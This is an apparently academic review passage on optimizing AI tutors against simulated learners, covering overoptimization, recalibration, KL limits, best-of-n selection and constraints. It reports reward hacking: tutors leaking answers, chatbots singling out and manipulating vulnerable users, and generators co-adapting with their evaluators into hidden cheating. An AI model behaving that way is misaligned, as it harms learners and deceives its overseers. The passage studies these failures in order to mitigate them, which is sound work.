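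Checking with a held-out model reveals even less after training on an ensemble, because the models share most of the remaining error. If designers choose the artifact with the highest mean score across five models, its expected mean is 3.25, and its expected score on a sixth model with the same correlation is 3.10. The close agreement would reassure most people, but the true uptake is only 1.93. Designers also have to avoid retraining the generator whenever the held-out score is disappointing, because its success would then come to depend on the held-out model's errors too.

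In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on a mathematics tutor. They trained it on a simulated student that tracks what it has mastered and has five adjustable traits, such as perseverance and attention. Another language model rated each dialogue on eight qualities, including accuracy, emotional support and whether the tutor gave away answers. They then compared the trained tutor with the original model on three simulated students, two of them from the earlier tutoring projects SocraticLM and MathDial.

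| Simulated student | Original model | Trained tutor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL's own | 79.6 | 92.9 | 13.3 |
| SocraticLM | 78.6 | 93.5 | 14.9 |
| MathDial | 82.3 | 93.3 | 11.0 |

The gain was larger on the SocraticLM student than on PEARL's own and somewhat smaller on the MathDial student, so the tutor had learned more than the quirks of the student it trained with. But all three students are played by language models, and they are alike in how rarely they struggle. For each, fewer than 5% of the student's turns contained a wrong attempt, fewer than 2% showed a misconception, and at most 2.9% showed frustration or loss of interest. If these figures are too low for real pupils, we cannot tell from the table how well the tutor handles the pupils who need it most.

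The simulated replies look realistic one at a time. When experts saw a real pupil's reply next to one from PEARL's student, they correctly told them apart 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But that test used conversations between pupils and human tutors, so it doesn't show that the simulated student would react like a real pupil to a tutor that had trained on it.

The scores also measure the tutor's side of the dialogue, not what the student could do afterwards. The rows of the table use different students but apparently the same judge. The scores for PEARL's own student are identical to those Chang and colleagues report from the judge they used in training, so this judge probably rated the other two sets as well. It had learned from 803,000 ratings by Gemini 3 Pro. Chang and colleagues also found a gain of 15.1 points with an outside judge, but that judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro,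 a newer model from the same family.

Some evidence suggests that the training judge had come to overrate the tutor. It scored the trained tutor at 92.9 and GPT-5.1 at 91.8, while the outside judge scored GPT-5.1 higher, 85.7 to 84.2. Teachers who compared dialogues without knowing which tutor was which also preferred GPT-5.1, choosing it in 52% of cases and the trained tutor in 38%. The training judge's scores for the two tutors were close, so the reversal could be chance, but its direction is what we would expect if training had exploited that judge's errors.

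The teachers preferred the trained tutor in 64% of cases and the original model in 31%. This is the paper's best evidence that training improved the dialogues. But the student in those dialogues was simulated, and Chang and colleagues leave open whether real students would learn more. Testing the tutor with more simulators could not answer that question.

### Randomized students

Designers can also train on a new simulated student each time instead of combining a few models. Engineers call this domain randomization and use it to prepare robots for conditions that a single simulation would miss. Tio and colleagues applied it to their program for choosing the next subtopic. At the start of each training session, they randomly drew a new topic with its own prerequisites, the number of successful exchanges needed for each subtopic, and the set of subtopics that the student already knew. The program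 wasn't given the last two and had to infer them from the student's answers.

They evaluated the program on ten new topics. When it was told directly whether each simulated answer was right or wrong, it brought the student to full mastery within 100 exchanges in 93.3% of sessions. A simple rule that went through the subtopics in a fixed order, moving on after three right answers in a row, did so in 41.7%. When one language model put the answers into words and another interpreted them, the program succeeded in 78% to 82% of sessions, depending on the tutor.

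The lower figures come from a harder test, but it used the same student model as training. The training formula determined whether each answer was correct, and the language model only put the answer into words. So the evaluation shows that the program can handle new topics and noise in reading the answers, as long as students learn as the formula assumes.

Randomization varied the numbers in the formula but not its form. In every training session, students still forgot nothing and made no progress without the prerequisites. Errors from these assumptions are perfectly correlated across students, so averaging over even a million students doesn't reduce them. Tio and colleagues could also vary the form, for instance by having some students forget between sessions or letting some progress without a prerequisite.

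### Learners that a generator can single out

Training a tutor on varied simulated students rewards it for working out who it is teaching. Designers usually want this, since a beginner needs different help from an expert. But if a few of the students are easy to exploit, the tutor can learn to recognize and exploit them while teaching the others properly.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) found this behaviour in chatbots trained to win the approval of simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest. Nobody has shown the same behaviour in a tutor trained on learning gains, but the incentive would be the same.

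Suppose an honest lesson produces a gain of 0.30 for every student. A small group, 2% of the simulated students, copies any answer that appears in the dialogue, so giving them the answer produces an apparent gain of 0.95. If the tutor does this only with them, the average proxy score rises to

0.98 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.313.

If the tutor mistakes 2% of people for such students, and those people learn nothing, average human uptake falls to 0.294. Neither change would be easy to notice in a summary of results. A designer who read 20 randomly chosen dialogues would have a two-in-three chance of seeing no leak.

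Switching from the average to the worst-off group of students would not help, because the exploited students have the highest scores. Designers should instead report the gains for each type of simulated student separately and look for suspiciously large ones. Filtering out bad dialogues with a language-model judge is less dependable. In tests by Williams and colleagues, it helped in some settings, but in others the chatbots learned subtler manipulation.

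A second learner model is useful if it reads the same dialogue. In ordinary training on a mixed population, each dialogue has one simulated student, so no other model scores it. Designers can take the dialogues with the largest gains, give the transcripts to different learner models at the same skill level, and test those models on new problems. If the gain disappears, the tutor probably exploited a weakness of the original student. Some good lessons will also fail this check, because the tutor may have tailored its explanation to one student's misunderstanding. Someone therefore has to read the transcripts before drawing a conclusion.

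## When should the learner model be refitted to real people?

Several learner models can share an error, and only tests on people can reveal it. To recalibrate a learner model, designers test the generator's current artifacts on people, then refit the model to what those people learned. Most designers fit the model only once. Yang and colleagues, for example, trained StudentSim on real learners' records and kept it frozen while using it to reward their chess tutor.

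### Why a fitted model goes stale

A learner model can become outdated because training moves the generator towards artifacts that were rare or absent in the fitting data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the same shift in language models trained on human judgments. Refitting fixes this only temporarily, because further training moves the generator away from the new data too.

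Learners also change, even if the lessons stay the same. In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) used records from an online learning platform for the five school years from 2019–20 to 2023–24. They drew ten samples of 50,000 assignments from each year, fitted several models to each sample and tested them on later years. A neural model that tracks individual exercises started with an AUC of 0.92, against 0.84 for Bayesian knowledge tracing. Over four years, the neural model's AUC fell by about 0.17 and that of Bayesian knowledge tracing by about 0.03. On the fitted trend lines, the neural model lost 0.049 a year and Bayesian knowledge tracing lost 0.010, so the neural model's lead would be gone after about two years.

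Lee and colleagues could not determine what had changed. The period includes the pandemic, and the number of students fell from 437,500 in 2020–21 to 50,896 in 2023–24. The share of correct answers also fell every year, from 72.8% to 66.0%. No generator was optimizing exercises against these models, so a model used for optimization would probably lose accuracy faster.

### The recalibration cycle

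Designers start with a learner model, the human data behind it and a version of the generator that they have already tested on people (the accepted version). One round has six steps:

1. Save the accepted version, then optimize the generator against the learner model for a limited stretch.
2. Produce artifacts with the new version and choose a sample to test.
3. Randomly assign people to these artifacts and measure their uptake.
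4. Refit the learner model to the new results together with the old ones.
5. With separate people, compare the new version's uptake with the accepted version's, and compare the refitted model's predictions with the results.
6. Continue from the new version or roll back to the accepted one.

The fifth step answers two questions, and the decision depends on both:

| Did uptake rise? | Does the refitted model predict it well? | What to do |
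|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Accept the new version and continue |
| Yes | No | Accept the new version, but repair the model before optimizing further |
| No | Yes | Roll back and optimize again with the refitted model |
| No | No | Roll back and change the form of the model |

Refitting may need only a few people per artifact, because the model pools results from many artifacts. The check compares only two versions but has to be precise. Using the earlier figure, each check needs 786 people to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so five rounds would need nearly 4,000 people for the checks alone. The number of people needed for checks is the main reason not to refit constantly.

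Because the check determines which version survives, the held-out test at the end needs people who took part in none of the rounds.

### Choosing the artifacts to test

Top-scoring artifacts are worth testing on real people because training will produce more like them, and because the learner model is most likely to overrate them. Artifacts on which several learner models disagree are also useful, since the results show which model was wrong. The rest of the sample should be a random draw from the generator's current output.

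Without random artifacts, designers can't tell a stale model from the winner's curse. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the best of 100 artifacts scored 3.55 and had an uptake of 1.77. The gap between score and uptake would be just as large on the day the model was fitted. Random artifacts in that example have an average error of zero, so a clear gap between their average score and average uptake means that something has changed.

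Testing randomly chosen artifacts on people can also reveal lessons that the model underrates. If designers test only the lessons with the highest scores, they never collect the data that would correct a good lesson's low score. But a purely random sample would probably miss rare faults. If one artifact in a thousand exploits the model, a random sample of 30 has only a 3% chance of including one.

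People must also be assigned to artifacts at random. Suppose a tutor gives hard problems to students who would score 80 on the test whichever problems they got, and easy problems to students who would score 50. A model refitted to these records could attribute a 30-point gain to hard problems even if difficulty made no difference. Chung and colleagues faced this problem in Taipei because neither group in their main trial received problems of random difficulty. To estimate the effect of difficulty and compare sequencing methods in simulation, they had to use a pilot study in which a program chose difficulty at random. The pilot provided usable records from only 43 students.

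### A worked example

Suppose a lesson can contain 1 to 12 worked examples, and x examples produce a true gain of 10x − x² points. A few examples help, but too many leave no time for practice. Designers have tested lessons with one, two and three examples on people and measured gains of 9, 16 and 21 points.

The straight line that fits these results best is 3.33 + 6x. Because it always rises, the optimizer picks the maximum of 12 examples, with a predicted gain of 75. The true gain is 120 − 144 = −24. The designers test this lesson, add the result to their data and refit.

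| Model | Tested values of x | Best x according to the model | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 75 | −24 |
| Quadratic curve | 1, 2, 3, 12 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Straight line | 1, 2, 3, 12 | 1 | 18 | 9 |

With the new point, a quadratic curve matches the truth, and the optimizer uses it to find the best lesson. But the best straight line is now about 22 − 3.7x, which slopes down, so the optimizer picks a single example. That lesson is worse than the three-example lesson the designers had already tested. More rounds would not help, because the line still slopes down however many times they test a single example and add the 9 points to the data.

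Refitting therefore works only if the model can represent how people actually learn, at least from artifacts close to the best ones. Standard knowledge tracing cannot do this for spaced practice, however often designers refit it.

In this example, a quadratic curve through the first three results would have found the best lesson without any refitting. But real measurements are noisy. If each average had a standard error of one point, the curve would have a 21% chance of bending upward, in which case the optimizer would pick 12 examples again. Testing the 12-example lesson reduces the standard error of the estimated bend from 1.22 to 0.07. The worst lesson is therefore very informative, but the people who receive it learn less from it than they would from a better one.

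Smaller steps avoid that lesson and can make even the straight line useful. Suppose the designers allow only one more example per round and refit the line each time:

| x | Predicted gain | True gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27.3 | 24 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 31 | 24 | 7 |

The true gain falls at six examples, so they roll back to five, the best lesson. The model was wrong throughout, but it correctly predicted the direction of change until the last step, where they caught the mistake by comparing it with people. With real people, a one-point fall could easily be noise, so the check needs many of them.

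### What should trigger a new round?

The simplest trigger is a fixed schedule. Lee and colleagues suggest that more complex knowledge-tracing models may do well if researchers refit them every two to three years. That may suit a model that only predicts answers, but a generator can change much faster. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a mathematics tutor without a penalty, and it learned to leak answers in a run of about two days. If a generator is training against the learner model, the refitting schedule should therefore be based on training steps as well as months.

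Another trigger for refitting is the gap between predicted and measured uptake. It responds to changes in both artifacts and learners, and it can give a warning while uptake is still rising, as it did at four and five worked examples. But designers have to keep testing people to measure it, and small gaps are hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 people on the current artifacts and 100 on a comparison lesson, measured uptake has a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations, so a gap below about 0.28 could be noise. For top-scoring artifacts, designers should compare the gap with its size just after the last refit, because the winner's curse keeps it above zero even then.

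Distance from the fitting data is cheaper to monitor because it needs no new people. One way to express it is the effective sample size, roughly the number of old records that still count as evidence about the current artifacts. Each record receives a weight w, the probability that the generator now produces such an artifact divided by the probability of finding it in the fitting data. The effective sample size is

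(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Suppose the model was fitted to 1,000 lessons whose lengths follow a normal distribution, and the generator's lessons have the same spread but a longer average. If the average shifts by one standard deviation, the effective sample size falls to about 370. If it shifts by two, the effective sample size falls to about 18. Small shifts in many features can have the same effect, as when each of 16 independent features shifts by half a standard deviation.

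This trigger's weakness is that someone has to choose which features to measure. If the measure covered only wording, the programming exercises with the give-away progress display would look close to ordinary exercises. The trigger would also miss any change in how students respond to the same lessons.

Distance from the training data can also be misleading. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compares language models that were trained with different degrees of caution before being optimized further. The most cautious models' answers were slightly closer to the reward model's training data than the least cautious models' answers (a distance of 0.163 against 0.175), but disagreement within an ensemble of reward models was higher for them (2.09 against 1.80). If that disagreement reflects error, a distance alarm would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

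The triggers work best together. Distance can prompt a small test on people before the generator has moved far, and the gap in that test can determine whether to refit. A schedule then covers slow changes in learners that the other two triggers have missed.

### Refitting without new people

Designers who can't afford new tests could try refitting the model to the old results, reweighted to suit the current designs. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) proposed this in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* for proteins and materials, where laboratory tests are expensive. They refit the predictor at every step of the search, using the weights described above to make old records count for more when they resemble the current designs.

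Their main experiment searched for materials that remain superconducting at high temperatures. Nobody made these materials, and their "true" temperatures came from a model fitted to a database of 21,263 known superconductors. For all six search methods tested, refitting raised the median temperature of the selected designs by 8 to 33 kelvins compared with not refitting. With one method, the median rose from 43 to 71 kelvins even though the predictor's typical error also rose, from 7 to 13 kelvins. The search had apparently reached better but less familiar materials, so a predictor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how useful refitting has been.

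Reweighting the data cannot replace testing artifacts unlike any in it. In the worked example, putting all the weight on the lessons with two and three examples gives the line 6 + 5x. This lowers the prediction for 12 examples from 75 to 66, but the optimizer still picks 12. Fannjiang and Listgarten recommend combining refitting with a limit on how far the search can move, and suggest skipping the refit when the effective sample size is too small.

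Researchers have since applied similar ideas to language models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the original human judgments and retrains the reward model after every few updates of the generator, which improved results on summaries and chatbot answers. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every training step. It uses the reward model's own scores to sort the generator's current answers into good and bad, discards the ambiguous ones and trains the reward model on the rest.

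That seems risky for a learner model. If it scores leaked answers highly, it will sort them into the good group and become more confident about them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a generator and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle on a new, better-hidden form of cheating. It concludes that outside human judgments remain necessary.

### Repeated rounds with reward models

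Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied repeated refitting with fresh judgments in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In each of four rounds, the current generator produced pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a judge picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimized the generator against it. The judge was a much larger reward model that stood in for people, so this evidence comes from simulation.

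In the first round, heavy optimization eventually drove the judge's scores below zero. By the fourth round this no longer happened, as long as each round restarted from the original generator. Part of the improvement came from more data, since keeping the judgments from all rounds worked best. But the scores also improved a good deal when each reward model learned only from the latest 1,000 instructions, the same amount of data as in the first round, so that improvement came from judging more recent answers.

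Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one.

The results also favour restarting the generator from an earlier version. When Wolf and colleagues continued each round from the previous round's generator, it could not recover from early overoptimization, and its average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Repeated training had made its answers less varied, which left less for a better reward model to select from. Starting each round between the old and new versions gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. For a generator of lessons, this suggests that refitting the learner model may not be enough once training has gone wrong, and that designers may also have to restart from a saved earlier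 version.

### The nearest experiments with learners

No published study seems to have run the full cycle with human learners. Adak and colleagues found hardly any optimized tutors that researchers had tested on people even once. Some experiments have run parts of the cycle.

In *Optimizing Instructional Policies*, Lindsey, Mozer and colleagues (2013) optimized teaching directly on people. They fitted a smooth curve that predicts test scores from the settings of the lesson, without modeling how a learner's knowledge changes, and refitted it as results came in. The program chose each new setting by its predicted score plus an allowance for uncertainty, so it explored at first and later concentrated on settings with high predicted scores.

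In their first experiment, 100 people recruited online had 30 seconds to learn which of two sports teams went with each of six faces. The program varied how long each face stayed on the screen, from a quarter of a second to five seconds. The estimated best duration was 1.15 seconds, and the estimate hardly changed after about 40 people. Another 100 people took part in a conventional experiment, with 20 at each of five durations. Their results roughly agreed with the curve from the first 100 people but showed no clear pattern on their own.

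The second experiment taught an invented word for objects that are easy to grasp. Each person saw 25 examples and then classified 24 objects without feedback. The program tried different policies for how quickly the examples became harder and how often consecutive examples came from the same category. After testing 200 people, Lindsey and colleagues compared the best policy with three alternatives on new people, 50 per policy. The best policy produced 68.6% correct answers, compared with 66.6%, 65.7% and 60.9% for the alternatives, but only its lead over the lowest-scoring alternative was statistically reliable.

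They calculated that they had only a 10% chance of detecting a two-point difference. By a rough extrapolation from their figures, an 80% chance would take 800 to 900 people per policy. The experiment therefore illustrates that searching for a good policy can take far fewer people than checking it. The search also had only two settings to adjust, and a smooth curve over two settings is far easier to fit than a model of every lesson a language model might write.

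Direct optimization also works on a large scale when there are few options. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) describes programs that used students' results to learn which prepared hint or explanation to show after a mistake. In a comparison of more than 166,000 practice sessions, the programs beat random choice in all six science courses. In biology, the share of sessions in which students reached the practice target rose from 67.6% to 71.2%. But random choice is a weak baseline, and success within a session may not last.

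The Taipei trial came closest to recalibrating a learner model during teaching. For the first three of the ten modules, Chung and colleagues predicted each student's starting values from the pilot data. From the fourth module on, they used data from the course's earlier modules. This updated their estimates of who learned quickly and of the range of students to expect.

It did not update the equation for learning. If E is the expected number of serious attempts a student needs and c is that student's eventual minimum, the model predicts that after a problem of difficulty a, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard),

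new E = c + (E − c) × exp(−τ(1.2 + a)),

where τ is the student's learning speed. With τ = 0.2, an easy problem closes 21% of the distance to the minimum and a very hard one closes 57%. Chung and colleagues built in this advantage for hard problems by hand. The course data could not have tested it properly anyway, because the program did not assign difficulty at random.

The trial also had no group whose model was frozen after the pilot, so we can't tell whether the updates contributed to the gain of 0.15 standard deviations. If they accounted for a third of it, detecting their contribution would take about 6,300 students per group. An easier test would be to assign a few problems at random in every module and compare how well the frozen and updated models predict what students do next.

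## How hard should the generator be allowed to optimize?

Designers can also leave the learner model unchanged and restrict the generator. They can limit how far optimization moves the generator's outputs from those it produced originally, or forbid some outputs altogether. Limiting this distance can work well against exploits that the generator rarely produced before optimization, but it does little against those it already produced often.

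### Measuring the distance

The usual measure of optimization pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting generator produces artifact x with probability p(x) and the optimized one produces it with probability q(x), then

KL = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The KL is zero for identical generators and grows as the optimized one concentrates on artifacts that used to be rare. For picking the best of n artifacts, it depends only on n:

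KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 0.19 for n = 2, 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.2 for n = 10,000.

A very small KL guarantees that little has changed. If uptake is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, its average can't move by more than √(KL/2), which is 0.1 for a KL of 0.02. But this bound also limits improvements, and it rules out nothing once the KL reaches 2.

### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score changes with distance. Their gold standard was itself a model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters that stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized a language model against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the large one. With d = √KL, the true gain R followed

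R = d(a − bd) for best-of-n,

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. They proposed the first formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning it is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The formulas also give the cost of stopping too early or too late:

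| Distance d, relative to the peak | Share of peak gain, best-of-n | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 60% |
| 50% | 75% | 85% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 150% | 75% | 89% |
| 200% | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the distance to the peak loses at most a quarter of the gain, while going twice as far as the peak loses either 39% or all of it. A designer who doesn't know where the peak is should therefore err on the side of stopping early. If best-of-n peaks at n = 1,000, half the distance is about n = 11, so choosing the best of 11 artifacts would provide three quarters of the gain.

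A KL limit found for one method does not carry over to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods.

### What later work confirms and revises

Human ratings now support the start of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used several people's ratings of the same summaries, translations and stories. They proved that for small distances the gain is approximately

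R = Ad + Bd²,

which is the best-of-n formula with a = A and b = −B. A is √2 times the covariance of score and rating, divided by the standard deviation of the score. B tends to be negative when items with extreme scores have below-average ratings. Designers can estimate both from a few hundred rated items before optimizing anything. On items held out from the estimate, the two-term formula predicted the gain better than A alone.

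However, the test covered only KL values up to 0.10, and picking the better of two artifacts already has a KL of 0.19. The test therefore confirms the initial rise but doesn't show whether a peak follows, and Choi and colleagues warn that a negative B means gains are slowing and doesn't predict a decline. When they trained a language model, the gain, as measured by a reward model, was about half of what ideal optimization would give at the same KL. A lesson designer could estimate A and B from measured uptake instead of ratings, but nobody seems to have done this.

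The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but could not give a clear formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one for a simplified setting with independent, normally distributed qualities. With M comparisons to learn from, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, KL).

Optimizing beyond a KL of about log M cannot add much and may do harm, so the KL limit should rise with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In best-of-n, KL is close to log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many candidates.

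In the experiments, M ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the peak gain grew about as slowly as the formula predicts, though for the smallest reward model log M fitted almost as well as the square root of log M. A model again stood in for people, this time one with 70 billion parameters. The derivation also assumes that a shortage of data is the reward model's only source of error. A learner model that leaves out spacing has an error that more records of the same kind won't fix, so its safe limit need not rise with the data.

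### The KL penalty

Many designers subtract a penalty from the score during training and maximize

average M − β × KL,

where β sets the price of moving away. The ideal solution multiplies each artifact's starting probability by exp(M/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.25, an artifact that scores 0.5 higher than another becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to it.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. At a given KL, it raised the proxy score but did not change the true score. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

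The penalty does not depend on whether the generator moved toward better lessons or toward a fault. Take the earlier example in which one artifact in a thousand triggers a fault that adds 10 to its score. Suppose the generator reaches the highest average score possible within a KL of 3.6 nats. Then 55% of its artifacts trigger the fault, and average uptake is only 0.71, compared with 1.90 if the fault did not exist. The generator uses about 3.1 of the 3.6 nats to make the fault common, which leaves 0.5 for better lessons.

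Heavy-tailed errors can make a KL limit useless. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the score is heavy-tailed, some generators have an average score as high as one likes and a KL close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from the errors, uptake from these generators' artifacts can be no better than at the start. Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t^2.5. A generator can raise its average score by at least 1 if it produces artifacts above t with probability 1/t. The KL is then about 0.06 for t = 100 and 0.001 for t = 10,000. If scores were normal with variance 1, the same rise would require a KL of at least 0.5.

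Designers can prevent this by capping the score. Many learner models already have a cap, since nobody can answer more than 100% of a test correctly. The cap has to apply to each artifact, because if it applies only to the average, a generator can reach it by producing a few extreme artifacts and otherwise stay the same.

A KL ceiling does not stop exploits that were common from the start. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that, without a leakage penalty, leaks rose from 29.3% to 89.5% of dialogues. That rise alone requires a KL of only 0.80, about as much as picking the best of five samples. A limit strict enough to prevent it would also prevent most useful changes.

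Designers also have to check whether their software reports KL per token (a word or part of one) or for the whole output. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while its proxy reward rose. The logged KL stayed below 0.01. If that were the KL of whole answers, sampled accuracy could have moved by only about 6 points from its starting point. The logged values are therefore probably averages per token, which would add up to a few nats over an answer of several hundred tokens. A limit for lessons should be set on the KL of the whole lesson.

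### Early stopping

Designers can choose a stopping point by testing checkpoints on people. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a rule that instead uses the proxy score and an upper limit on how wrong it can be. For a generator that writes one artifact at a time, the error is measured by the angle θ between two lists, the proxy scores and the uptakes of all possible artifacts, after subtracting each list's average. The cosine of θ is the correlation between the lists. Training stops when the increase in proxy score per unit of change in the generator's probabilities falls below sin θ times the steepest rate possible.

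Suppose worksheets A, B and C have uptakes of 0, 3 and 2 and scores of 0, 2 and 3. The correlation between uptake and score is 0.79, so sin θ is 0.62. A generator that starts out writing each worksheet a third of the time has an average uptake of 1.67. Training first eliminates A, leaving 40% B and 60% C, which raises average uptake to 2.4. The score can then rise only by replacing B with C, at 33% of the steepest rate. This is below sin θ, so the rule stops training. Continuing until only C remained would have lowered average uptake to 2.

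The rule is safe because it allows for every possible uptake within the angle, but this caution can lower the uptake it reaches. If the scores in the example had been exactly right, the rule would still have stopped at an uptake of 2.6 instead of 3.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids that a program learns to cross. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. It never fell when they applied the rule, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the world.

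The guarantee requires θ to be at least as large as the real angle. If designers set θ too low, the generator may do as badly as one trained without the rule. The rule also assumes that the score rises more and more slowly per unit of change. If that assumption fails, the rule still prevents a decline but may stop optimization sooner than necessary.

The first assumption is hard to meet for learner models. The angle depends on everything the generator could write, but designers can measure uptake only on a sample. A correlation of 0.8 among ordinary lessons may be much lower when strange ones are included.

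### Picking from a few candidates

The simplest limit is best-of-n with a small n. Unlike a KL limit, it guarantees that selection makes no artifact more than n times as likely. With n = 16, a fault that affects one artifact in a thousand can appear in at most 1.6% of the selected artifacts. In the earlier example with that fault, the best of 100 artifacts had an uptake of 1.61, compared with 0.71 for the generator optimized as far as the same KL allowed.

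Choosing from fewer candidates gives up some uptake, and how much depends on how good the learner model is. With normally distributed errors, the best of 16 has an uptake of 1.25, against 1.77 for the best of 100. Choosing the best of n artifacts also doesn't train the generator, so designers have to produce and score n artifacts for every one they use. Common exploits still get through. If 29.3% of a tutor's dialogues leak the answer, there is an 82% chance that at least one of five candidates will leak it, and a score that rewards leaks will probably pick such a candidate.

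*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, so if uptake rises at first, designers could test a few increasing values of n on people and stop when uptake first clearly falls. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyses a softer version of best-of-n, which picks one of the n candidates at random but gives higher-scoring ones a better chance. When the proxy is wrong, an intermediate preference for high scores gives the best balance between gain and error.

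### Hard constraints

A hard constraint rejects any artifact that violates it, even one whose score is high enough to outweigh a leakage penalty. It suits common exploits that designers can describe in advance, but it fails whenever the check misses a violation.

In *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) tested two constraints on a simulated tutor, with no human participants. The tutor taught 27 Python concepts to three types of simulated student and chose among eight actions, such as giving a hint or setting an exercise. It chose using a contextual bandit, a program that predicts the immediate reward of each action in the current situation and favours actions that have high predicted rewards or that it has rarely tried.

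The flawed part of the reward was engagement. Encouraging the student raised engagement more than any other action but, by assumption, taught nothing. One version of the tutor optimized engagement alone. Another had a mixed reward of 50% mastery, 30% engagement and 20% suitability of the action, and it chose encouragement even more often. The constrained version had the same mixed reward, but it could teach a concept only after the student had learned its prerequisites, and the cognitive demand of its actions had to average at least 0.4 over any ten actions. Olukola and Rahimi rated demand from 0 for encouragement to 1 for a challenge.

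Their index of reward hacking is

(reward ÷ highest reward of any version) × √((v₁² + v₂² + v₃²)/3).

v₁ is how often the student made too little progress, v₂ is how often average demand was below 0.4, and v₃ is how often engagement exceeded mastery by more than a set ratio. The constraints lowered the index from 0.317 to 0.102.

The index partly measures whether the tutor obeyed the constraint, because v₂ counts violations of the minimum demand. The fourth column of this table recalculates it without v₂:

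| Version | Share of encouragement | Index | Index without v₂ | Average gain in mastery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 25.8% | 0.645 | 0.611 | 0.012 |
| Mixed reward | 32.6% | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.013 |
| Mixed reward with constraints | 12.2% | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Mastery only, no constraints | 1.9% | 0.105 | 0.093 | 0.018 |

Most of the fall remains, so the constraints did more than satisfy their own measure. The simulated students also learned more than they did under the mixed reward, but the difference was not statistically significant, and removing engagement from the reward worked about as well as adding constraints. The problem here was a wrong goal, which designers can sometimes correct directly. The study didn't test whether constraints help when the goal is right but the learner model is wrong, because it treated simulated mastery as the truth.

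Both constraints seemed to matter. The index was 0.240 without the prerequisites and 0.264 without the minimum demand. In some runs without the minimum, the tutor repeated one action for 85% to 93% of the session. Removing the prerequisites also raised violations of the minimum demand from 6% to 60%, even though that constraint was still on. Olukola and Rahimi attribute the increase to less varied actions, but it also shows that the minimum was not a strict limit in practice.

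A generator can also exploit the constraint itself. Six encouragements and four challenges average exactly 0.4, so a tutor could spend 60% of its time on an action that teaches nothing and still comply. Olukola and Rahimi also point out that hard exercises on concepts the student has already mastered satisfy the minimum without teaching anything.

### When the constraint is wrong

The main objection to hard constraints is that they encode the designer's theory of learning. If that theory is wrong, the constraints exclude good artifacts, especially unfamiliar ones.

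For example, explanations made up two thirds of the actions of the simulated tutor that optimized mastery alone. It fell below the minimum demand 39% of the time, yet its students learned as much as the constrained tutor's. In this simulation, the minimum ruled out much of what an equally good teacher did. It might also be wrong for real beginners, who often gain more from studying worked examples than from solving problems. The ratings are assumptions too. When Olukola and Rahimi lowered all the intermediate ones by 20%, the constrained tutor's existing sessions violated the minimum 74% of the time. They also acknowledge that real encouragement can keep a struggling student going.

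The Taipei trial suggests how a sensible constraint could harm human learners. Beginners gained the most from the harder, optimized sequences, but the trial's pilot could have led a cautious designer to limit them to easy problems.

However, optimized teaching policies have worked best on people when theories of learning constrained them. A new generator also has no track record, so the designer's theory may be the best evidence available at first. The designer can relax the constraints as evidence from human learners accumulates.

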